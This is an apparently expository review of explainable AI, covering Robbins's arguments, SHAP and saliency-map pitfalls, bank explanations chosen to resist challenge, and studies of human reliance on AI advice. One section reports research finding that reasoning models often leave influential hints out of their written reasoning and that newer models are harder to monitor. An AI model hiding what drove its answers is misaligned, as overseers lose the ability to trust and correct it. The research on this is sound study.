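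Robbins would also exempt the mole classifier, despite its lower accuracy on dark skin. If it labels a mole as malignant, the patient only gets a biopsy. The classifier also outperforms dermatologists, who go by a few rules of thumb and struggle to describe what a malignant mole looks like. Nobody requires them to explain this first impression, so Robbins sees no reason to require an explanation from the algorithm.

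However, the classifier also labels moles as benign, and a patient whose melanoma it misses may go home untreated. That decision would need an explanation under Robbins's own test of harm. It seems to be exempt because dermatologists can't fully explain such decisions either, and because researchers can measure how often the classifier is right. If so, potential harm alone doesn't determine which decisions need explaining. OsloMet's blog post *AI and explainability, a non-problem?* is otherwise sympathetic to Robbins, but it lists disagreement about this among the problems he leaves open.

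### The catch

Robbins names his third argument after Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*, in which airmen can stop flying bombing missions only if they are insane, but asking to stop proves that they are sane. In steps, the argument is:

1. An explanation helps an overseer only if the overseer can tell whether the considerations in it are acceptable.
2. An overseer who can tell this knows which considerations are acceptable for the decision.
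3. Anyone who knows which considerations are acceptable can write them as rules for a conventional program.
4. If such a program is available, there is no need for machine learning.
5. Therefore, wherever an explanation would help an overseer, there is no need for machine learning.

Robbins applies this to loans. If the explanation for a rejection is that the applicant is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin, the loan officer can see that these are terrible reasons and throw out the rejection. If the explanation for an approval is that the applicant has low debt relative to savings and high income relative to rent, the officer can see that these reasons are relevant. But then, Robbins argues, the bank could have programmed the two ratios directly and left out height and race. OsloMet gives an example of such a program, which rejects an application if the debt-to-income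 ratio exceeds 2 and otherwise accepts it.

An explanation is also no help when there are no agreed considerations for justifying a decision. Robbins imagines an algorithm that paints modern art and explains each brushstroke. Nobody could use the explanations to overrule a brushstroke, because there is no agreed list of what justifies one.

He concludes that machine learning should not make any decision that needs an explanation. The bank would have to stop using its network to reject applicants and go back to hand-written rules, though it could keep using machine learning to detect card fraud.

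Step 1 has some experimental support. In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, Xuhai Xu and colleagues showed pictures of skin conditions to doctors and lay people. Digital Health Insights reports that the lay people were easily swayed when the AI sounded confident. The weak point of the argument is step 3.

### Judging a reason without being able to write the rule

The main published reply is Buijsman's *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (2023). People are very good at recognising cats, and at telling whether someone else has recognised a cat on the right basis, but writing rules for when a picture shows a cat has proved very difficult. Similarly, people can tell whether a driver is good and acts for appropriate reasons without being able to describe fully how they drive. According to Buijsman, this difficulty is why researchers turned to machine learning. Robbins's dermatologists, who can judge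 moles better than they can describe them, are another example.

This refutes step 3 as a general claim. It is less clear how much it helps with loans, because loan officers are probably much less reliable at recognizing good borrowers than people are at recognizing cats, and banks have used hand-written lending rules. A better objection for loans, which Buijsman does not make, is that "knowing which considerations are acceptable" can mean being able to judge a consideration when it comes up, being able to list all the acceptable ones in advance, or knowing how much each of them should count. Steps 1 and 2 establish only the first of these, but step 3 requires the other two.

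Suppose the officer is certain that a borrower's risk depends only on the share of income spent on debt payments and the number of years in the current job. Anna spends 45% of her income on debt payments and has had her job for ten years. Ben spends 30% and started his job six months ago. If each year in the job offsets one percentage point of debt payments, Anna's adjusted figure is 35 and Ben's is 29.5, so Ben is the safer borrower. If each year offsets two points, the figures are 25 and 29, so Anna is safer. The officer can't work out which of them should get the loan without knowing how to weight the two factors. OsloMet's rule has the same gap, because knowing that debt is relevant isn't enough to set the threshold at 2. The bank can guess the weights and the threshold, or it can estimate them from past loans, as machine learning does.

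Robbins could answer that the bank should then use machine learning to produce a scorecard that the officer can read. This is a good answer in some cases. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, cite a stroke-prediction model that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods and was as easy to interpret as the scoring methods doctors already use. But machine learning would still have produced the scorecard, so the catch would count only against opaque models (Robbins does say in a footnote that he is discussing deep learning), and only where a readable model is about as accurate. It would no longer show that explanations make machine learning redundant.

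An officer can also recognise a bad reason for a lending decision, such as the applicant's height, without having a list of the good ones. Robbins could reply that the bank can remove height from the inputs before training, and would then need no explanation to catch it.

That works for factors that are always unacceptable, but many are acceptable in one case and not in another. Suppose the model rejects an applicant because of an eight-month gap in employment, and the officer sees from the file that the applicant was on parental leave. The officer can recognise this exception when it turns up, whereas a programmer would have to foresee it, along with illnesses, military service and whatever else might explain a gap. Sometimes the factor is acceptable but the data is wrong. If the explanation is a high debt-to-income ratio, the officer may check the figure and find that it includes a car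 loan the applicant has already paid off. A hand-written rule would have produced the same error, so the explanation would be useful even if the rules were right.

In *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, Brand and Nannini (2023) describe a bank employee whose principle is to lend only to people who can repay. Given an explanation, the employee can compare the model's reasons with this principle and either adopt them or reject the output. The principle is much less detailed than a rulebook, but it lets the employee assess considerations that nobody thought to list, such as a work contract that ends a year before the loan does.

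Cinà and colleagues give a medical example. An explanation that singles out a patient's body mass index and glucose level may be enough for a doctor to consider whether the output is sensible. The doctor may also distrust an output because the model gave no weight to a lab result the doctor finds worrying. The doctor can make either judgement without a formula for the patient's risk.

Scans and photographs are harder, because single pixels have no meaning. If the explanation highlights an area where the doctor sees a kidney, the doctor can't tell whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. For such images, step 1 alone may well be enough to show that the explanation doesn't help.

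### Reasons that nobody has seen before

Robbins considers a diagnostic algorithm that relies on a very specific eye colour. A doctor could not immediately say whether this was an acceptable reason. But researchers could test whether the colour is associated with the disease, and if it is, doctors or a conventional program could then use it. Robbins grants that explanations are valuable in this way, but calls the benefit epistemic rather than ethical. The explanation adds to medical knowledge but cannot justify the patient's diagnosis.

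The distinction is hard to maintain because the patient needs a decision before the research is finished. A doctor who learns that the diagnosis depended on eye colour has a reason to order another test, which might prevent unnecessary treatment. That dependence alone would not justify assuming the opposite diagnosis, since nobody yet knows whether wrong diagnoses depend on eye colour more often than right ones do.

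Cinà and colleagues point out that developers can act on strange reasons even earlier, by discarding a clinically implausible model before it reaches a trial. That might spare the trial's participants some harm, but developers could also throw away a model that had found something real.

Cheon objects that giving the officer or doctor control over the system is only one purpose of explanation, and that applicants also need explanations for their trust in the system to be warranted. Cheon argues that a trustworthy lending system must be both competent and responsive to the applicant's interests and values, and that good test results do not establish responsiveness. Robbins argues that applicants can't assess a debt ratio, but Cheon replies that they may need an explanation even if it is not enough on its own.

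Robbins accepts that purposes other than control can justify giving applicants explanations, so Robbins and Cheon disagree less than Cheon's criticism suggests. The objection that an explanation helps only someone who already knows the right reasons has little force against those purposes. An applicant can contest a rejection based on a car loan they have already paid off without knowing anything about how banks should weigh debt.

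### Outputs that someone can check

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He divides the outputs of AI systems into verifiable and non-verifiable ones. A person can check whether a picture contains a cat by looking at it, and a biopsy can show whether a mole is cancerous. Robbins also counts moves in games such as chess as verifiable, because they contribute to a clear win or loss.

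The non-verifiable outputs include what he calls "ideals", such as the best candidate for a job. Even if the person hired does well, someone else might have done better, and reasonable committees disagree about what makes a candidate good. He also discusses loan rejections under this heading. Text and images from generative AI are also non-verifiable in his sense. People can check the assertions in a text, but no single text is the correct one.

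Robbins denies that explanations have ethical value for either class. If a doctor can order a biopsy, the biopsy gives the doctor all the control that an explanation was supposed to provide, and a bad chess move has no ethical importance. With ideals, he agrees that a person would find it extremely difficult to endorse or reject an unexplained output, but he thinks the available methods, which estimate after the fact how much each input contributed to an output, can't help. Relying on them, he suggests, is like asking outsiders to guess how a hiring committee reached its choice from only the applications and the name of the winner. A model that never receives an applicant's race may also use a combination of other features that stands in for race without anyone recognising it. He recommends avoiding black-box models wherever interpretability is required.

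The 2019 and 2025 papers seem to conflict, because the catch assumes that people can write down the relevant considerations, whereas the later paper emphasises that machine learning finds patterns people can't articulate. Although Robbins does not present them this way, the two papers can be combined into a dilemma. Either people can articulate a model's considerations, in which case they can program them and don't need the model, or they can't, in which case no explanation will convey them. This dilemma is a stronger argument than the catch alone, but it leaves out models that combine familiar considerations in proportions nobody could have guessed, as in the case of Anna and Ben.

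The division into verifiable and non-verifiable outputs is also blurry, because some outputs could be verified but in practice are not. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 moles are malignant and that the mole classifier is right about 90% of both kinds. It labels 116 moles as malignant, 18 of them correctly. If all these patients have biopsies, the 98 false alarms are corrected. The other 884 patients go home, including 2 with cancer, and nobody checks their results. Biopsies could verify those outputs too, but performing all 1,000 would defeat the purpose of the classifier. So in practice, biopsies let the doctor correct the classifier only when it labels a mole as malignant.

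Checking the diagnosis can also be dangerous. Taking a sample from a suspected brain tumour means operating on the brain, so a doctor has to decide whether the scan justifies the risk. An explanation that helped with this decision would have ethical value even though the operation could later verify the diagnosis. Robbins's argument works best for a face match at a border, where an officer can check the traveller's papers in a few seconds.

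A bank can only partly verify its loan decisions. It eventually learns whether the borrowers it approved repay, possibly after the money is gone, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. The model's output is also a probability, so one applicant repaying after scoring 0.38 doesn't show that the score was wrong. The bank could lend to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject and compare their repayments with their scores. This would check the scores as a group, at the cost of some bad loans, but the officer still wouldn't know whether to approve a particular applicant.

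A hiring ranking fits Robbins's non-verifiable class best, but people can still check parts of it. If the system left April out of its top three because it predicted that she would soon leave, an employer could test such predictions against the records of past employees. No record could show whether an employer ought to prefer a candidate who will stay for five years to a more talented one who will stay for two. Robbins rightly says that in hiring, people need to evaluate the criteria themselves. He adds that merely pointing to a criterion is useless, because the committee will want to know why it matters. But the committee can ask why a criterion matters only if it knows the system used it. So on Robbins's own account of hiring, an accurate explanation would have ethical value, and his case against explanations for rankings depends on whether existing methods can provide accurate ones.

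## Do current explanations show how the system reached its output?

Most explanations of black boxes are post hoc, meaning a separate method produces them after the model has given its output. Such an explanation can be plausible and still be wrong about the model. For example, if a lending model rejected an applicant because of their postcode, an explanation that mentions only income and debt might make sense to a lender, but it would leave out the actual reason. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output. It is hard to measure because nobody has the true explanation of a black box to compare with.

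### Counterfactuals, surrogates and attributions

A counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, is the easiest kind to check. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, give the example of a Mr Smith, who would have received a loan if his income had been €10,000 higher. An algorithm finds such a change by searching for an application close to the real one that the model would accept. Anyone with access to the model can confirm the result by running the altered application. But there are usually many such changes. The statement about Mr Smith's income would be true even if he would also have received the loan with a different postcode.

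A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates the complicated one around a single case. The best-known method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs them through the black box and fits a simple formula to the scores, giving the most weight to the copies most like the original. The officer might learn that an extra €1,000 of income adds 0.01 to the score. This holds only for similar applications. Suppose the applicant earns €35,000 and the real score stops rising once income reaches €40,000. The formula predicts that a €10,000 raise would add 0.10, but it would actually add only 0.05.

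Feature attribution assigns each input a number for its share of the output. The simplest version uses the gradient, the rate at which the output score changes when one input changes slightly. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline input, such as an all-black image, moves in small steps to the actual input, and adds up the gradients along the way. SHAP, probably the most familiar method for data like the bank's, uses Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its members.

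### What "income: 0" means

Shapley values are easy to compute by hand when there are only two features. Suppose the loan model uses only income and debt, and gives an applicant a score of 0.2, below the threshold of 0.5. SHAP estimates the score without a feature by substituting other applicants' values for it and averaging the results. The score is 0.5 with neither feature known, 0.6 with only the applicant's income known, and 0.3 with only the debt known.

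The attributions have to account for the drop from 0.5 to 0.2. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature becomes known, taken over all the orders in which the features could become known. Here there are two orders:

| Order | Change due to income | Change due to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1 | 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 |
| Debt, then income | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 |
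| **Average** | **0** | **−0.3** |

Income played a part in the rejection, but the officer, seeing "income: 0, debt: −0.3", will probably conclude that it didn't and that there is no point in checking the payslip. Income raises the score by 0.1 when the debt is unknown and lowers it by 0.1, from 0.3 to 0.2, when this applicant's debt is known. The model may have learned that high earners are good borrowers in general but are overstretched when they have heavy debts. Correcting a mistyped income could therefore change the score.

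The number for debt is misleading too. An officer who adds 0.3 back to the score would expect an applicant with the same income and ordinary debts to score 0.5, the threshold, but the model's average score for such applicants is 0.6.

There is no mistake in the calculation. Shapley values divide up the difference between this applicant's score and the average score, whereas the officer wants to know what would happen if one of the figures were different. With more features the gap between the two only becomes harder to see. (It also becomes harder to compute the values at all: 20 features have more than a million combinations of known and unknown, so the software usually has to approximate.)

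Researchers have drawn the officer's conclusion in earnest. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, quote a study of eligibility criteria for clinical trials whose authors took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on patients' survival. Bilodeau and colleagues then proved that the problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

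- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a reference group, the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model merely adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. Suppose an officer uses the attribution for income to decide whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the score. The officer has one guaranteed chance of being right for models in which it would raise the score, and another for models in which it would lower it. If the models can be about as complex as ordinary neural networks, these two chances add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than a coin toss.

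The reason is easiest to see in a model whose only feature is income. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If two models both give the applicant 0.4 and average 0.5 over all applicants, the attribution is −0.1 in both. Yet an extra €1,000 of income could raise the applicant's score in one model and lower it in the other. The general proof works similarly. However a model behaves near the applicant, one can adjust its behaviour far away to produce any chosen attribution.

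This is a worst-case result and might not hold for the models that training actually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They took 20 examples from each dataset, raised and lowered one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and recorded the network's output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting whether to raise or lower a feature and at identifying which features the output was sensitive to. On simple tabular data, plain gradients and LIME could do better. On images, every method they tried was about as good as guessing.

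Bilodeau and colleagues suggest skipping the attribution and running the model many times with altered inputs. This works well for a loan officer who wants to know how income affects the model's output, since testing 20 incomes takes only 20 runs. But the officer couldn't test every combination of features. Ten values for each of 20 features give 10²⁰ possible applications, so the officer would have to guess which combinations are worth trying.

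### Heat maps

For images, an attribution is usually a heat map, also called a saliency map. In 2018 researchers were choosing between attribution methods largely by whether the maps looked right. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that do not depend on how the maps look.

In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the new heat maps with the originals. Random weights destroy what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change completely. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. This network has learned nothing about how the images relate to their correct labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.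 If a heat map for CT scans stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not have explained anything about the diagnoses.

Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients from one of the network's last layers, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back from the output to the pixels, failed. Its maps did not change at all in the test with random weights, however much of the network the researchers randomised. Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after many layers were randomised, but the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for the label and which counted against it.

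Adebayo and colleagues compared the heat maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network. Some of the maps looked very similar to that output. This may be why people found the maps convincing, since they would expect a bird classifier to rely on the bird's outline.

The checks became a standard test for new methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified the weaker methods so that the outline largely disappeared when the network was random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, among the methods it tested, all those that leave the gradients unmodified respond to random weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the tests to networks that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers*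 (2025) used the random-weights test on a newer type of image model. The 2018 failures therefore do not apply to all heat maps.

Passing the test with random weights, however, proves very little. A pattern of meaningless dots computed from the weights would also pass, because it would change whenever the weights changed.

A stricter test is to delete the parts of the input that an explanation rates highest. If those parts mattered, the probability of the original output should fall quickly. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) applied this test to text by removing sentences from a prompt one after another. In its main comparison, its own attribution method outperformed simpler versions in all 40 tests, by 11% on average. This ranks the methods but doesn't show how faithful the best one is. Some of the fall in probability may also occur because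 a prompt with half its sentences missing is an unusual input.

### When the bank chooses the explanation

All of this assumes that whoever produces the explanation wants it to be faithful. Bordt and colleagues call such contexts cooperative. Examples are a developer looking for faults in their own model and, more or less, a company building a skin-cancer tool with doctors. A bank and an applicant it has rejected are in what Bordt and colleagues call an adversarial context. The applicant may want to challenge the decision as discriminatory, so the bank has an incentive to give an explanation that makes the decision hard to contest.

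The bank could choose which explanation to give without lying. Suppose the model lowers the score of everyone in the applicant's postcode. If the bank uses SHAP with all its applicants as the reference group, the postcode gets a negative attribution. If it compares the applicant only with other people from the same postcode, the attribution is exactly 0, because replacing the applicant's postcode with theirs changes nothing. Both calculations are correct, and comparing the applicant with "people in your area" sounds fair. The bank could also use a different method, or choose among the counterfactuals that would have got the applicant the loan.

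An applicant who sees only the explanation cannot detect this. Bordt and colleagues argue that an outside examiner can at best check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and that an examiner who can do more would do better to test the model's decisions directly. They conclude that post hoc explanations cannot achieve the law's transparency goals in adversarial contexts, and that a society unwilling to leave the bank any discretion would have to require interpretable models.

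A regulator could prescribe one method and one reference group for all banks. This would remove much of the bank's choice, but applicants would still get "income: 0". The argument is also weaker for the officer, who works for the bank and can usually rerun the model. But the company that sold the model to the bank may prefer officers not to find too many faults in it.

### A language model's written reasoning

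Some AI systems produce explanations without a separate method. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language, before they answer. If a bank used one to assess applications, the officer could read the steps. But the steps may leave out something that influenced the answer, because the model learned to write text that leads to good answers, whether or not that text is a complete account.

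To test whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer, researchers give it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 study at Anthropic, which makes Claude, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was also longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that the reasoning is complete.

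Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found a higher rate for DeepSeek-R1 in a similar test: 59%, against 7% for the comparable DeepSeek model without reasoning training. The training therefore seems to help, but the gap between 39% and 59% for the same model suggests that these rates depend heavily on which hints and questions are used.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model family and training method predicted this rate better than size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to the user's own opinion (53.9%). A keyword search found acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the private reasoning but only 28.6%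 of the final answers. An officer who sees only a model's final explanation may therefore miss much of what the model wrote before it.

These percentages are less certain than they look because they depend on a judgment about what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

When the reasoning does not mention a suspicious factor, how much less the officer should suspect it depends on how often the model discloses such factors. Suppose the postcode is decisive in 100 out of 1,000 rejections, and the model never mentions it otherwise. If the model discloses it 40% of the time, about the lowest rate in Young's test, then 960 rejections do not mention the postcode, and it was decisive in 60 of them. When the postcode is not mentioned, the officer's estimate of the chance that it was decisive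 should fall only from 10% to about 6%. At a disclosure rate of 90%, it should fall to about 1%. The written reasoning of the best models could therefore be quite strong evidence if rates from quiz questions carried over to loans, but nobody should assume that they do. Young cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

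Planted hints are artificial, but the problem also occurs without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in answers to ordinary questions. A model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, giving a different plausible argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and neither reveals the model's leaning towards "yes". Reasoning models again did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

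Written reasoning may become less informative as models become more capable. Lindsey (December 2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If a model can solve a problem without writing the steps down, its written reasoning may omit the steps that mattered to its answer.

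### Looking inside the network

The alternative is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find out what a network's internal parts do and how they combine to produce an output. For a long time, single neurons (the units described at the start) looked like the wrong parts to study, because the same neuron seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

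Many researchers therefore trained a second network to re-express the model's activity as a larger set of "features", only a few of which are active at any time. Circuit tracing builds on this. As *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes it, the technique replaces parts of the model with a more readable substitute and draws a graph for a single prompt. The graph runs from the words of the prompt, through the features, to the possible next words. Each arrow's weight is the activity of the feature at its start multiplied by the strength of that feature's effect on the next one.

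Circuit tracing comes closer than anything so far to explaining how a single output came about, but it explains the replacement model rather than the original. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, points out that a graph can be perfectly consistent with the replacement model and still mispredict the original. It tests for this by switching off a feature in the original model and comparing the actual effect with the one the graph predicts. Explanations drawn from a network's internals are therefore not automatically faithful and still need to be checked.

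Recent work has returned to analysing single neurons directly, without replacing them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of neurons can be as compact as circuits made of learned features. In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that earlier pessimism about neurons rested on misread examples and weak tools. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate units. Roughly 90% of these units had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Responses that seem unrelated are often linked by a chain of associations. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and ended up also responding to "do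 it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job.

Some independent work supports this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to a model's output and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. One neuron does the same thing in two unrelated contexts, pushing the model towards the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) showed that another model could use short written descriptions of neurons to distinguish passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

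All this is encouraging, but it is still a long way from explaining one decision. Knowing what each neuron does doesn't tell the officer which neurons mattered in this case or how they combined. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to Cammarata, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model has to keep active at each token (a word or part of a word) for its predictions to get only slightly worse. Google's largest Gemma 3 model needed about 286,000. Reading their descriptions at one per second would take 79 hours for a single token. The compact circuits of Arora and colleagues suggest that a particular choice may depend on far fewer neurons. But Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get even one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and a loan decision would presumably draw on many facts.

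Someone would also have to reduce those neurons to a few considerations that an officer could weigh, and each simplification could leave out the consideration that mattered. The evidence on readable neurons comes from language and image models, so it may not hold for a bank's network, which works on columns of numbers.

So far, readable neurons have been more useful for overseeing systems than for overseeing individual cases. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them to detect harmful text, steer models, and help an auditor find hidden behaviours trained into a model. Lindsey says that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks completely by taking them apart, but now gives priority to detecting misbehaviour that does not appear in a model's written reasoning and to finding the causes of behaviour that has already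 gone wrong.

### What an imperfect explanation is good for

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by about fifty researchers from universities and companies, calls explainable AI paradoxical. Post hoc methods explain a black box with a second, simpler model. If the second model were completely faithful to the first, the first would no longer be a black box, and nobody would need the explanation. So any explanation that is needed is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Afroogh and colleagues would rather have experts verify what AI systems do than keep trying to explain them.

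The argument works against a surrogate that claims to reproduce the entire model, but not against explanations in general, because an explanation can be true without being complete. For example, the officer can run the model once to confirm the statement "With half the debt, this applicant would have scored 0.6", even though the model remains as opaque as before. The paradox's other point, that an explanation's faithfulness is unknown, is still a serious problem for heat maps and chains of thought, which are harder to confirm.

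*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that these methods are useful even though they only approximate a system's reasoning, just as scientists' idealised models are useful despite being literally false. The paper cites an experiment in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its input, and another in which radiologists who saw heat maps were more accurate at finding lung lesions. It also argues that explanations can help doctors justify their decisions when combined with information about how a system was built and how reliable it is.

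Whether this defence succeeds depends on what the explanation is for. It is convincing when the explanation points a person to something they can check. If a heat map leads a radiologist to a shadow on the lung, the radiologist can judge the shadow, and it hardly matters whether the network responded to the shadow or to something next to it. Developers looking for faults can likewise treat a strange explanation as a hypothesis to test. An approximation is good enough for predicting what a model will do if its predictions prove correct, which developers can measure.

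This argument is less convincing when the explanation is meant to justify a decision. If a doctor accepts a diagnosis because the system has a good record with similar patients, that record justifies the decision, and an explanation that may not show how the system reached its output adds little.

The defence fails when the question is whether the system used a reason it should not have. Herbert asked this about April, and an approximate explanation may leave out the consideration that worries him. Hatherley and colleagues concede that post hoc explanations cannot reliably reveal when a system relies on a spurious correlation.

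An approximation is also no help to an applicant who wants to know what to change. In a footnote, Hatherley and colleagues imagine a manager who rejects a proposal to improve the company's technical infrastructure and blames the budget, but is really worried about how the changes would affect their own role. Lack of money may be a good justification, but the manager would still say no if the money turned up. Likewise, an applicant who spends two years paying off debts because of an unfaithful explanation may be rejected again.

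## Do people catch more AI mistakes when they are given explanations?

Even a faithful explanation helps oversight only if it changes what the overseer does. The loan officer can go wrong by accepting a wrong output, which researchers call overreliance, or by overruling a right one, which they call underreliance. Suppose the model is right in a share a of cases, and the officer follows a share f of its right outputs and overrules a share c of its wrong ones. If there are only two possible answers, the share of final decisions that are right is

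a × f + (1 − a) × c.

An experiment can find that explanations improve decisions without showing that they help people catch errors. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and an officer catches half of its mistakes but also overrules 10% of its right outputs. The officer's decisions are then right 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 88% of the time. If explanations persuade the officer to overrule only 5% of the right outputs, accuracy rises to almost 93%, although the officer catches no more mistakes than before. Whether explanations help people catch errors therefore has to be measured separately, on the cases in which the AI was wrong.

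### How well people use an AI's advice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 199 online workers to say whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant judged 16 reviews, giving an answer, seeing the AI's answer and then having the chance to change their own. They earned 12 cents for every correct decision. About half also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had influenced the AI most. In the group without explanations, accuracy fell from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it.

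Buijsman cites this as a case of people wasting the advice of an accurate system, because the AI was right about 86% of reviews in general. But Schemmer and colleagues picked the 16 reviews so that it was right about exactly half of them, so participants would have gained nothing by always following it. It is more informative to look at how often people switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed with it:

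| | AI right, participant wrong at first | AI wrong, participant right at first |
|---|---|---|
| **Without explanations** | 30% | 28% |
| **With explanations** | 39% | 31% |

Without explanations, people could hardly tell good advice from bad. They were almost as likely to switch answers when it was a mistake as when it was an improvement. People who saw explanations were no better at resisting bad advice. They did accept more of the good advice, though this difference was only just statistically significant, and their accuracy rose from 53.9% to 56.3%.

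Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), tested professionals. He hired 181 recruiters to decide which of 44 applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview for a software job, and used the applicants' scores on an international test as the right answers. Some recruiters worked alone. The others had an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or practically all of the time, and they knew which. The results for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check, on the last 32 applications, were roughly:

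| AI assistant | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 72% | 20 |
| **75% accurate** | 75% | 30 |
| **85% accurate** | 74% | 19 |
| **Practically perfect** | 85% | 19 |

The experiment is known for finding that recruiters did worse with the better of the two imperfect assistants. The gap in accuracy was one percentage point and could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). The gap was larger on a second measure that also accounted for the recruiters' confidence, but it was only borderline significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the finding would replicate. He also points out that the instructions differed in more than the percentage: recruiters were told that the 85% system had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the 75% system had performed "well" and made "some mistakes".

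The difference in time is much clearer, but it doesn't quite fit the paper's title. Recruiters with the 85% system spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while those with the 75% system took ten seconds longer. Perhaps the weaker system made people more careful, rather than the better one making them careless.

The recruiters also overruled the AI too often. Those with the practically perfect system still got about 15% of their decisions wrong, which they could only do by rejecting correct recommendations. Collins notes that those with the 85% system would have been about 11 percentage points more accurate if they had accepted its every recommendation.

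Telling people how accurate a system is seems to change how often they agree with it only a little. Buijsman reports an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which people agreed with a system 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone to show that people working with an AI rarely do better than the AI alone. When the AI is better than people at a task, its help may improve their decisions slightly, but their involvement tends to make the decisions less accurate than the AI's own.

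### Adding explanations

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to review cases of sepsis and set doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. For some cases the doctors saw an AI's suggested doses, and for others they also saw which factors had influenced the AI most. The suggestions shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without the explanation and 85 with it. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not predict whether they followed the explained suggestions, and several doctors commented that the listed factors made no physiological sense.

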